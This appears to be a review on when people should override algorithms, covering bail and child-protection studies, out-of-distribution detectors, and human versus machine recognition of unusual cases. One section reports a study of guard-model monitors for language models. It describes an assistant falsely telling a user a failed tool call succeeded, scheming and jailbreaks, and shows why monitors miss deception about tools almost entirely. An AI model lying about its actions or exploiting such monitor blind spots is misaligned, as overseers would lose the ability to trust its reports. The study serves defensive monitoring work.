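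Output figures, available for about a quarter of hires, gave no sign that managers were accepting shorter service to get more productive workers. The study had no data on job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all declined would seem to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers kept only groups of applicants with at least as many greens as hires, where such a mistake is less likely.

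Among the hiring managers, exceptions tended to be a sign of poor decisions, but among the judges, the better and worse ones overrode the algorithm about equally often. Counting overrides is therefore a poor substitute for checking how they turned out.

### Workers who saw the wrong score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, and they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the cases it rated most dangerous. A fault turned some of the program's inputs to zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the program's launch.

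Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. These extra investigations were often justified. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, but for only 15% of the others in that range.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They dismissed 34% of all the referrals that the program marked for mandatory investigation, and 43% of those that it marked by mistake. A wrong flag made a dismissal only somewhat more likely. (Some dismissals of correctly flagged families may also have been reasonable, since risk is only one of the things workers have to consider.)

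None of this shows that anyone noticed the fault. Workers had the details of the call and could open the records the program drew on, so someone who ignored the score would also have investigated more of the underrated families. Judging cases independently protected children when the program failed, but when the program works, it can lead a reviewer who is less accurate than the program to overturn good decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether the workers did better overall than the score alone would have.

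The workers had also learned the job before the program arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start afterwards would do as well. Reviewers may correct a machine less readily than a colleague. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as given by either a person or an AI system. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part, and they were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark when they believed AI had given it. This lowers *s* in the break-even condition.

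### Newer trials in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in another American county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

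The teams did not simply follow the score, and having it did not make them investigate more of the high-scoring children. For legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated how the algorithm would have done by itself, and concluded that teams with the score probably did better.

One reason overriding the score can help is that the score used only past child-welfare records, while the team also had the new allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score prompted teams to talk more about family structure and about what had changed since earlier reports. Another reason is that the score predicted how likely a child was to be removed from home, while the team had to decide whether an investigation would do any good. If a family is at high risk but would gain nothing from another visit, it is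 sensible to override the score even though its prediction is accurate.

In a similar trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had the score, more of the highest-risk children received services or entered foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell. This supports giving workers such a score. But the trial compared supervisors with and without the score, so it can't show whether overriding the score helped or hurt.

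### What good overriders know

The successful child-protection teams and the better bail judges seem to have gained from information that the algorithm did not use. Angelova and colleagues tested this for the judges by comparing those who were very likely worse than the algorithm with all the others, a larger group than the successful tenth. Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on its inputs. The researchers then built a model of each group's decisions using only those inputs. The worse group did worse than its model and the other group did better, so something outside the algorithm's inputs was affecting both groups' decisions, for worse in the first and for better in the second.

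Access to extra information was not enough, because both groups received the same kind of report on each defendant, with facts that the algorithm left out, such as whether the defendant was homeless and whether a court officer had noted a threat to other people. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, which predicted little, and to release people with warning signs that did predict misconduct. After a shift in which an unrelated defendant came in on a charge of serious violence while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

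In a survey about when they set cash bail, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Years of experience did not distinguish the groups. The only background characteristic that did was a career in law enforcement, and judges with one were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the evidence on private information as suggestive because there were only 62 judges.

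Telling people which information an algorithm already uses seems to help them use the information it lacks. People shown an algorithm's prediction often settle on a prediction between it and their own. This counts shared information twice and gives too little weight to a decisive fact that only the person knows, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. In experiments reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, showing people the algorithm's inputs reduced their prediction error by 25%, even though they could not see how it combined them. A further intervention that encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked reduced error by 34%.

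Seeing a model's reasons helped lenders in a similar way. In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), evaluators who saw the main factors behind a recommendation overrode it about as often as before, but their overrides were more accurate. They could notice when the factors were inconsistent. Explanations made no significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, so they may help only when they give the reviewer something to check.

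A reviewer's information advantage can also disappear. Many of the facts that the better judges may have used were already in the report, so a developer could add them to the next version of the algorithm. Rare facts are harder to build in, so they are the more lasting reason to keep a person who can override the algorithm.

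## How automatic detectors of unfamiliar inputs work and what they miss

The clinic in the earlier example could send patients with mechanical heart valves to a physician because their notes list the valve. When nothing in the notes marks a recording as unusual, a person or an OOD detector has to recognise it from the recording itself. Most detectors use numbers that the classifier already computes, so a developer can usually add a detector without retraining the system.

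### Scores from the classifier's output

A neural network that sorts inputs into *n* classes first computes a raw score for each class, known as a logit. It then converts the logits *z₁* to *zₙ* into probabilities that add up to one:

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]*.

The simplest detector flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this baseline in 2016, assuming that a classifier gives lower top probabilities to inputs unlike its training data.

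The energy score uses the overall size of the logits instead:

*S = log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]*.

A low top probability or a low energy score marks an input as unfamiliar. The two scores can disagree because the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Logits of 10 and 6 give a top probability of 98.2%, and so do logits of 4 and 0. Their energy scores are about 10 and 4, so an energy threshold of 7 would flag the second input and pass the first.

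### Distance from the training data

Other detectors look one step further back, at the network's features. These are the list of numbers *h* that its last internal layer produces and from which it computes the logits. To build a Mahalanobis detector, a developer runs the training cases through the network and works out the average feature list *μᵢ* for each class, along with a matrix *Σ* that describes how the features vary within classes. The score of a new input is its squared distance from the nearest class average, in units of that variation:

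*D² = minᵢ (h − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)*.

The simpler nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of the training cases and measures the ordinary distance from the new input to the *k*-th closest of them. Unlike the Mahalanobis formula, it doesn't assume that each class forms a single rounded cloud.

Suppose the clinic's network computes just two features, one for murmurs and one for sharp clicks. The average normal recording is at (0, 0) and the average abnormal one is at (4, 0). Within each class, the murmur feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the click feature 0.5, and the two vary independently. The logits depend only on the murmur feature. A new recording, of a mechanical valve, is at (4, 3).

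The network gives it logits of 4 for "abnormal" and 0 for "normal". The top probability is 98%, so the first detector passes it. The Mahalanobis detector compares it with the average abnormal recording, which is the nearer of the two:

*D² = (4 − 4)²/1 + (3 − 0)²/0.25 = 36*.

If the features follow bell curves, at least 95% of familiar recordings have a *D²* below 6, so a threshold of 6 flags this one easily.

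Suppose an ordinary patient with a faint murmur falls at (2, 0). The two logits are equal, so the top probability is 50% and the first detector flags the recording. The Mahalanobis detector passes it because its *D²* is only 4. The first detector has therefore flagged a familiar case that is hard to classify, while the Mahalanobis detector flagged a strange one that the network classified with high confidence.

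### Training on known outliers

A developer who has some examples of unfamiliar inputs can use them in training. In outlier exposure, the network learns its ordinary task and also learns to give every class the same probability when the input is a known outlier. Training minimises

*L = (loss on training cases) + α × (loss on outliers)*,

where the target for each outlier is a probability of 1/*n* for every class, and *α* sets how much the outliers count.

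A few examples can be enough if they come from the unfamiliar categories the detector has to spot. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a related method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, their detector had an AUROC of 96.2% without any outliers. One example from each unfamiliar category raised it to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.5%.

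Those examples came from the same ten categories as the test images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", and tested it on other kinds of outlier. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another experiment, outlier exposure cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, because the classifier had learned to give low confidence to too many images.

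Researchers can draw on a large supply of outliers. *AOE* (2026), for instance, trains a classifier on 200 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and takes its outliers from the other 800. A hospital has no such supply for conditions its staff haven't thought of.

### What a good score means in use

Fort and colleagues also tested the reverse, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one. Their Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 98.5%. At the threshold where it flagged 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, it also flagged 6.89% of the CIFAR-10 images.

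The two test collections are the same size, so about 14 flags in 15 were right. Suppose an organisation runs the same detector on 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It catches 95 of them and raises about 6,900 false alarms, so about one flag in 73 is right. If a reviewer spends one minute on each flag, finding the 95 takes about 116 hours. The false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%, about 70 times lower than it is, for half the flags to be right at the same catch rate.

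The name FPR95 is used for two different measures, so anyone comparing published figures has to check which one each paper reports. Fort and colleagues fixed the catch rate at 95% and reported the false-alarm rate. Most other papers set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. They then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, which is a miss rate.

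### The best current results on photographs

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on a strong classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 standard categories. The table gives the best result on some of the collections they used as unfamiliar images.

| Unfamiliar images | Missed at a 5% false-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 99.8% |
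| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

These figures overstate how well a detector would do in practice, because the researchers picked the best of the 21 separately for each collection after seeing the results. Different detectors did best on different collections, and an organisation has to choose one before it knows which unfamiliar inputs it will get. The collections in the last two rows have nearly the same AUROC, but at this threshold the detectors miss many more images in one than in the other, so AUROC alone doesn't show how many images a detector will miss.

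The hardest collection, Fi-ImageNet-1k, consists of mislabelled images from ImageNet itself. Annotators went through 2,597 test images that an earlier project had been unable to assign to any of the 1,000 categories, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside those categories. One showed a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, but was labelled as an electric ray. More than half showed something closely related to the category on their original label. Inputs like these are probably more dangerous in practice than plainly strange ones, because a wrong label for them looks reasonable.

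Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried models that match images with words. They gave each model the names of the 1,000 categories and a list of names for other things, and flagged images that matched the second list better. The best detector still missed 51% of the images when a language model wrote the second list, but only 6% when the list contained the correct names of the things in the test images. The model could evidently distinguish the fish from the ray when given the fish's name, but in real use nobody knows in advance which names to supply.

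Word-matching detectors show the same spread on the older CIFAR test. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 100% against handwritten digits and 91.8% against CIFAR-100. Fort and colleagues had scored higher against CIFAR-100 five years earlier with a network they had tuned on CIFAR-10.

### Features learned for another purpose

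The Mahalanobis detector flagged the mechanical valve only because the imaginary network had a feature for clicks. A network that learns to separate normal from abnormal natural valves gains little from such a feature. Without it, the recording's features would have exactly matched the average for abnormal hearts, so no formula applied to them could have flagged the recording.

Li and colleagues' main objection to detectors built on classifiers is that a classifier learns whatever features separate its own classes, and these may not separate those classes from anything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs.

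To estimate how much a better formula could help, researchers trained a simple linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using a network's features. Although it learned from examples of unfamiliar images, which a real detector doesn't have, it still made mistakes on the harder collections. A more complex classifier might have done somewhat better. Keeping only the features that mattered for a particular collection raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. But features chosen for one collection made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar images the system will receive.

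Another weakness of top probability is that it measures doubt about which class is right. A familiar photograph can produce that doubt if it shows objects from two ImageNet categories. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the familiar images, detectors based on the network's output had an AUROC of only about 60% in telling them apart from ImageNet-OOD images.

Estimating directly how common an input is in the training data seems more principled, but it is not enough to identify unfamiliar inputs without some idea of what they are like. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and unfamiliar ones are scattered around 2. An accurate model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same low probability, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. A bad model, centred well below 0, would rank the two kinds better.

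Larger networks and broader training data help because they produce more features, some of them useful. Fort and colleagues used a network trained on a much larger image collection and reached an AUROC of 96% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, up from a previous best published result of 85%. Li and colleagues also found improvement with scale, but it was slow. In the largest network they tested, missing features still accounted for more than five points of error on ImageNet-OOD. Their objection means that nobody can promise a detector will catch a new kind of input, though detectors work well on several of the collections in the table.

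### Medical images

A detector that does well on photographs may do badly on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on microscope images of tumour cells, video frames from gallbladder operations, and brain scans. The table compares their average AUROC on the harder unfamiliar images with the ImageNet photograph results reported in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026).

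| Detector | Photographs | Medical images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top probability | 85% | 53% |
| Energy score | 89% | 49% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74% | 79% |

The photographs were of the easier, plainly different kind, so the drop from one column to the other is weak evidence. The change in the detectors' ranking is stronger evidence, and Gutbrod and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared results for all their detectors with results on ImageNet. Detectors that use features tended to do better on medical images, while those that use the output did better on photographs.

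A classifier's output can mislead a detector because the classifier may be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. One surgical classifier recognised instruments in human gallbladder operations. When it labelled an instrument in a familiar frame as a grasper, its average confidence was 79%. In frames from kidney operations on pigs, which showed robotic instruments it had not been trained on, its average confidence in that label was 94%. Detectors that relied on the classifier's output had an average AUROC of 34% on those frames, worse than the 50% expected from random scores.

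The most successful detector, with an average AUROC of 96%, combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading. The detector separated tumour images almost perfectly when they came from another species, scanner and institution, but did much worse on a different human tumour from the same scanner and institution. It seems to respond mainly to how an image looks, which would help a hospital that changes its scanner but is less useful for spotting an unfamiliar disease.

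*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detectors on photographs of skin lesions that contained ink marks or colour charts, using classifiers trained on photographs without them. Most detectors did worse when the mark's colour was unlike the lesion's. For the Mahalanobis detector, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

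Across the skin photographs, the average drop was 7.1 percentage points for detectors that use features and 1.5 for those that use the output. Recolouring the same charts had a similar effect, so other differences between the photographs can't explain it. The researchers also added small squares to chest X-rays. The heart appears bright in these images, and the Mahalanobis detector was better at catching bright squares than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts and retrained the network, the detector became better at catching dark squares.

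The Mahalanobis formula may explain this. It divides each difference by the variation in the training data, so a difference counts for little in a direction where familiar images vary a lot. In the valve example, a difference of 3 adds 36 to *D²* on the click feature but only 9 on the murmur feature. Anthony and colleagues found that changes in the colour of the marks tended to lie in high-variation directions, and that removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors.

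The missed marks reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 on those with black ink. This weakness doesn't justify returning to output-based detectors, though. On colour charts unlike the lesions, the best feature-based detector had an AUROC of about 96%, against 77% for the best output-based one.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong decisions

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting a system's errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) defined a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, *{x : f(x) = the true answer}*, and argued that a safety monitor should flag any input outside that set, whether or not it resembles the training data.

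In one example, brightening photographs lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 13 points, but it still classified more than 80% of them correctly. A monitor that flagged all the brightened photographs as unfamiliar would therefore stop at least four correct decisions for every wrong one.

The choice of target also changes which detector scores best. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, compared top probability with a newer detector called GradNorm. When all the ImageNet test photographs counted as familiar inputs to let through, as in the usual test, top probability had a miss rate 27.5% worse than GradNorm's. When only the correctly classified ones counted, its miss rate was 16.6% better. Top probability is often low for photographs the classifier gets wrong, and the usual test treats flagging those as a false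 alarm.

In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, most of them trained on data with some wrong labels. Even the best detectors were poor at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier had got wrong. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for correctly and incorrectly classified familiar images, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) does so for 56 versions of one network.

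A detector that flags both unfamiliar cases and familiar but difficult ones is useful if the aim is only to stop wrong decisions. Confusing the two matters more when flagged cases go to a reviewer who is usually less accurate than the system. A physician may well do better than the system on a mechanical valve, which the system was not built for, but may be even less reliable than the system on a faint murmur in a natural valve. If the flag doesn't distinguish these cases, the physician can't tell from it whether overriding the system is likely to help.

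### Unfamiliar failures in language models

Developers of language models often add a guard model, a second model that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. It learns from labelled examples, so it may miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to include. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether out-of-distribution detectors could catch those failures.

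Existing guard models have learned from so many examples that it is hard to find a failure new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own and left seven kinds of failure out of the training data. In one, an assistant tries to use a software tool, fails, and tells the user it succeeded. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

They then added two detectors. One was the Mahalanobis distance in the guard model's features. The other was perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, from a model trained on safe conversations. The combined score was

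*S = S(guard) + λ × S(OOD)*,

with the weight *λ* as large as possible without lowering the catch rate for familiar failures. Adding the detectors raised the average catch rate for the seven unfamiliar kinds from 39% to about 45%. In a comparison across model sizes, a small guard model with a detector did at least as well as one 20 times larger without.

Catch rates varied widely around the average. The rate rose from 46% to 70% for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and from 37% to 51% for scheming. It stayed below 3% for insecure computer code and the two kinds of deception about tools, even with both detectors added. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so one false sentence in an otherwise ordinary exchange barely changes it.

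The 1% false-alarm rate also applies only to familiar conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding the Mahalanobis detector raised that to 98%. If 1,000 of 100,000 safe conversations were in Swahili, the combined monitor would flag about 980 of those and about 990 of the other 99,000, so this 1% of the traffic would roughly double the number of false alarms.

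Adding just 20 of the Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the share flagged to 7.6%, and the catch rate for real failures stayed the same. But a reviewer who can read Swahili first has to establish that the flagged conversations are harmless, because the detector's score cannot show this.

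## Whether people recognise unfamiliar inputs better than detectors do

Detectors miss many unfamiliar inputs, but that is a reason to rely on people only if people recognise more of them. Hardly any studies have tested this by giving people and an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector the same inputs and asking which ones are unfamiliar. Far more studies compare how well people and the AI system itself decide unusual cases, but they don't measure which is better at noticing that a case is unusual.

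### One person against one detector

Fort and colleagues directly compared a person with detectors in a side experiment. One of the researchers looked at a random mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, 20 at a time, and clicked on every picture that seemed to belong to one of CIFAR-10's ten categories, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Unclicked pictures counted as unfamiliar. Over 3,780 pictures, the researcher's AUROC was 95.9%, compared with 98.5% for the best detector on this task.

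The detector's lead may come from how the two were measured. The detector gave every picture a graded score, while the person could only answer yes or no. With yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is the average of the catch rate and the share of familiar pictures correctly passed. In use, a detector also gives yes-or-no answers once someone has set its threshold. At the 95% catch rate quoted earlier, this one passed about 93% of the familiar pictures, which gives an average of 94%, slightly less than the person's 95.9%. Another threshold might raise the detector's average a little, so the two were probably about equal.

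The human result still comes from only one person, and the researchers don't claim it is the best anyone could do. Some pictures in the collections are also mislabelled, such as a fox filed under "cat", which lowers the score of anyone who identifies them correctly.

The pictures were also of everyday things. The researcher had known what a frog looks like since childhood and had only ten categories to remember. The network had a similar advantage from its earlier training on a much larger image collection. A reviewer in a specialised job may have neither a short list of familiar categories nor a lifetime's experience of things that don't belong in them.

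Fort and colleagues also tested detectors on DNA sequences. A program receives a string of 250 letters, each A, C, G or T, and decides which of ten known classes of bacteria it came from. The unfamiliar strings came from 60 classes that biologists discovered later. The best detector reached an AUROC of 77.5%, and to catch 95% of the unfamiliar strings it also had to flag 68% of the familiar ones. The detector performed poorly, but a person reading the letters would presumably have to guess.

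The CIFAR result may not carry over to harder collections, even of photographs. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), the best of 11 detectors tested on one ImageNet network scored 81% on SSB-hard, whose categories closely resemble ImageNet's. A person might well beat that score, but they would first have to learn which 1,000 categories count as familiar.

### Defendants younger than the training data

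Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested a common explanation for why people rarely improve on an AI system that outperforms them. Most experiments draw the test cases from the same data as the training cases, which gives the AI an advantage. They expected people to contribute more on cases that differ from the training data.

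The researchers used three tasks. In two of them, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, or would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options. The researchers trained a simple AI model for each task on only part of the data, leaving out defendants younger than 25 or 26 in the first two tasks and biographies shorter than 281 characters in the third. Participants, who were recruited online, each judged ten cases from inside the training range and ten from outside it. The table shows how often people working without AI, and the AI alone, were right.

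| Task | People, inside range | AI, inside range | People, outside range | AI, outside range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The gap between people and AI shrank in all three tasks. In the two tasks about defendants, both got worse outside the range, and the gap shrank only because the AI got worse by more. People's accuracy fell by about five points, while the AI's fell by 13 in one task and nine in the other. Neither did well on young defendants, given that guessing would have scored 50% in both tasks. People improved only on the biographies, where the AI still led by eight points.

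The AI's accuracy also fell more than a typical user should expect, because the researchers chose the cut-offs to make it fall as much as possible.

Knowing that a case is unfamiliar to the system is useful only if someone else can handle it better. If a court learned that its program was unreliable for defendants under 25 and sent all of them to people like these participants, these figures suggest it would gain about nine correct predictions per thousand, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

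Liu and colleagues also found that, in the release task, people's answers matched the AI's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. The same difference appeared among participants who never saw the AI's predictions, so it can't simply have come from people seeing those predictions and spotting errors in unfamiliar cases. In five of the experiment's six versions, people's answers also matched the AI's correct predictions less often for young defendants. With the biographies, people who saw the AI's answers were no better at rejecting its mistakes outside the range than inside it.

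In three of the six versions, participants saw the AI's prediction for each case while they decided. None of these groups significantly outperformed the AI outside its range. In one version, participants could change a defendant's details and watch the prediction change. They found this useful, but it did not make them more accurate.

Remarks from 15 people in a pilot study suggest one reason. Some rejected a prediction because its explanation seemed wrong. One participant objected that the AI treated a violent charge as a sign that the defendant would comply with the terms of release. The researchers suggest that this pattern may be real, since people facing serious charges have more to lose, so what seemed odd to the participant was not necessarily an error.

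The study did not test whether people could pick out the unfamiliar cases, and they would probably have found it difficult. Defendants aged 22 are common in criminal courts, so a reviewer would notice nothing unusual in the file without knowing that the training data included no one under 25. A computer could flag every such case with a one-line check of the defendant's age.

### Cases that radiologists find unusual

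Radiologists often do notice that a case is unusual, and Cai and Peng (2026), in *A pretreatment multiphasic CT-based decision-support model*, recorded when they did. Their model distinguishes two kinds of liver tumour in children, one malignant and one benign. A junior radiologist with four years' experience and a senior one with 21 years' read the same 121 scans without seeing the model's answers. The junior radiologist also marked each scan that looked atypical or left them unsure. The published accuracies imply these numbers of errors:

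| Scans | Number | Junior radiologist | Senior radiologist | Model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked atypical or uncertain | 41 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| All others | 80 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The marks were much better at identifying the junior radiologist's own errors than the model's. They covered 13 of the radiologist's 14 errors but only four of the model's seven, a catch rate of 57%. Their false-alarm rate for the model's errors was 32%. The model was wrong more often on marked scans than on the others, but with so few errors, that could be chance.

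If a hospital had passed the marked scans from the model to the junior radiologist, it would have made 16 errors instead of the model's seven. If the junior radiologist had instead decided the scans that looked typical and the model had decided the rest, it would have made only five. This evidence comes from one reader at one hospital, so it can't support recommending that arrangement, but it does show that the cases a reviewer finds unusual may be the ones where the reviewer most needs help.

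However, every child in this test had one of the two tumours the model was built to distinguish. The study left out children in the hospital's records who had other liver masses. The model would have to give their scans one of its two labels, but a radiologist could well recognise that neither fits. Those scans would be a much better test of spotting exceptions than atypical examples of familiar tumours.

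Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, found AI errors that radiologists could spot easily. Two radiologists and two commercial AI systems looked for lumps in the lung scans of 102 patients. The radiologists found 90% and 94% of the 353 lumps and raised fewer false alarms than the AI systems, which found 89% and 80%.

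Both AI systems missed one large, conspicuous lump that both radiologists saw. One system's odds of detecting a lump were about three quarters lower if the lump was at least three centimetres across. One radiologist found all 20 lumps of that size. The researchers suspect that the systems had learned from screening scans, where most lumps are small and solitary, and so mistook large tumours for organs or harmless changes. Faint, hazy lumps were harder for people, and both AI systems caught one that both radiologists had missed.

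The same thing happens when the AI is the better reader on average. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026), 35 doctors and an AI model read 30 mammograms, ten of which showed cancer. The model found 80% of the cancers, compared with an average of 63% for the doctors, and raised fewer false alarms. However, the researchers chose the model's threshold using the same 30 cases, which inflates its results. The model missed one cancer that 22 of the 35 doctors caught, giving it a score of 0.087, below the threshold of 0.2.

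The model was wrong on seven cases and most doctors were wrong on six, but only one case was in both groups. Following the majority of doctors would therefore have corrected six of the model's errors and replaced five of its correct answers with wrong ones. Nothing in the study suggests that the doctors could tell when the model was wrong and when they were.

### Strange to a person, hard for a system

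A case looks strange to a person when it differs from that person's experience, which may overlap little with the system's training data. Some cases are unfamiliar to both the person and the system, as a scan of a third kind of tumour might be, but many are unfamiliar to only one.

The lung scans, for example, consisted of slices five millimetres thick, which is routine in that hospital. Watanabe and colleagues point out that developers typically train such systems on slices of about one millimetre, and that thicker slices blur the edges of small lumps. Every scan in the study therefore probably had thicker slices than the scans used to train the systems, but a radiologist who reads thick slices every day would not have found any of them strange.

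People can also be worse than a model at recognising unfamiliar inputs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes specially altered pictures that five people could recognise only about 8% of the time, although an AI model labelled them all correctly. A reviewer who overrode the model whenever they couldn't recognise one of these pictures would be wrong every time.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared more systematically how people and AI models named objects in pictures that had been blurred, faded, covered in noise or otherwise distorted. The strength of a blur can't be compared directly with the strength of noise, so they ranked all 65 versions by how much each reduced human accuracy. This ranking measures how hard a picture is for people, regardless of what the model saw in training.

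The models were usually more accurate than people on clear and lightly distorted pictures, but people often did better on heavily blurred ones. Human accuracy also varied less between kinds of distortion, whereas a model might do well on one kind and fail on another. This supports the belief that people are steadier under unfamiliar conditions, at least when recognising everyday objects. However, in 11 of the 65 versions, people did no better than could be explained by guessing.

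The researchers also compared which pictures people and models got wrong. For almost every model, people's errors overlapped more with other people's than with the model's. Some models, especially those trained on both pictures and text, made errors more like people's, but none matched the agreement between two people. All the models predate the leading systems of 2026, whose errors may be more like people's.

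If this holds for reviewers, a second person will tend to miss the same cases as the first, so a detector may add more than another colleague would. It would also mean that reviewers can't predict where a system will fail by imagining where they would fail themselves. A radiologist who finds hazy lumps difficult and large masses easy will spend time on the hazy lumps, although the AI may need checking on the large masses.

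### Blunders in Go

The board game Go shows that people can see serious errors in a system that is far better than they are. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reported that, in certain unusual positions, the program KataGo failed to protect large groups of stones that were about to be captured. Human experts could understand this weakness well enough to beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help, although they would have had almost no chance against it in an ordinary game.

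It is much easier to see that a group of stones is about to be captured than to find the best move, so the players didn't need to match the program's skill to see that something had gone wrong. The same applies to the heart rate of 600.

The weakness has been hard to remove. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a 2024 follow-up, tested three defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. Go programs may have improved since then.

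However, these players knew which weakness to look for. Someone watching the program's ordinary games would see many sound moves that look wrong. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a professional commentator at first took for a mistake, and AlphaGo won the game. A reviewer with the power to override AlphaGo would have been tempted to replace one of its best moves. The captured stones are a safer reason to intervene because anyone who knows the rules can check them.

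### The gorilla in the lung scan

People can also overlook things that are obvious once pointed out. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five lung scans for small lumps. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla that faded in and out over five images. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the gorilla was 48 times the size of an average lump, and 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report seeing it. Eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

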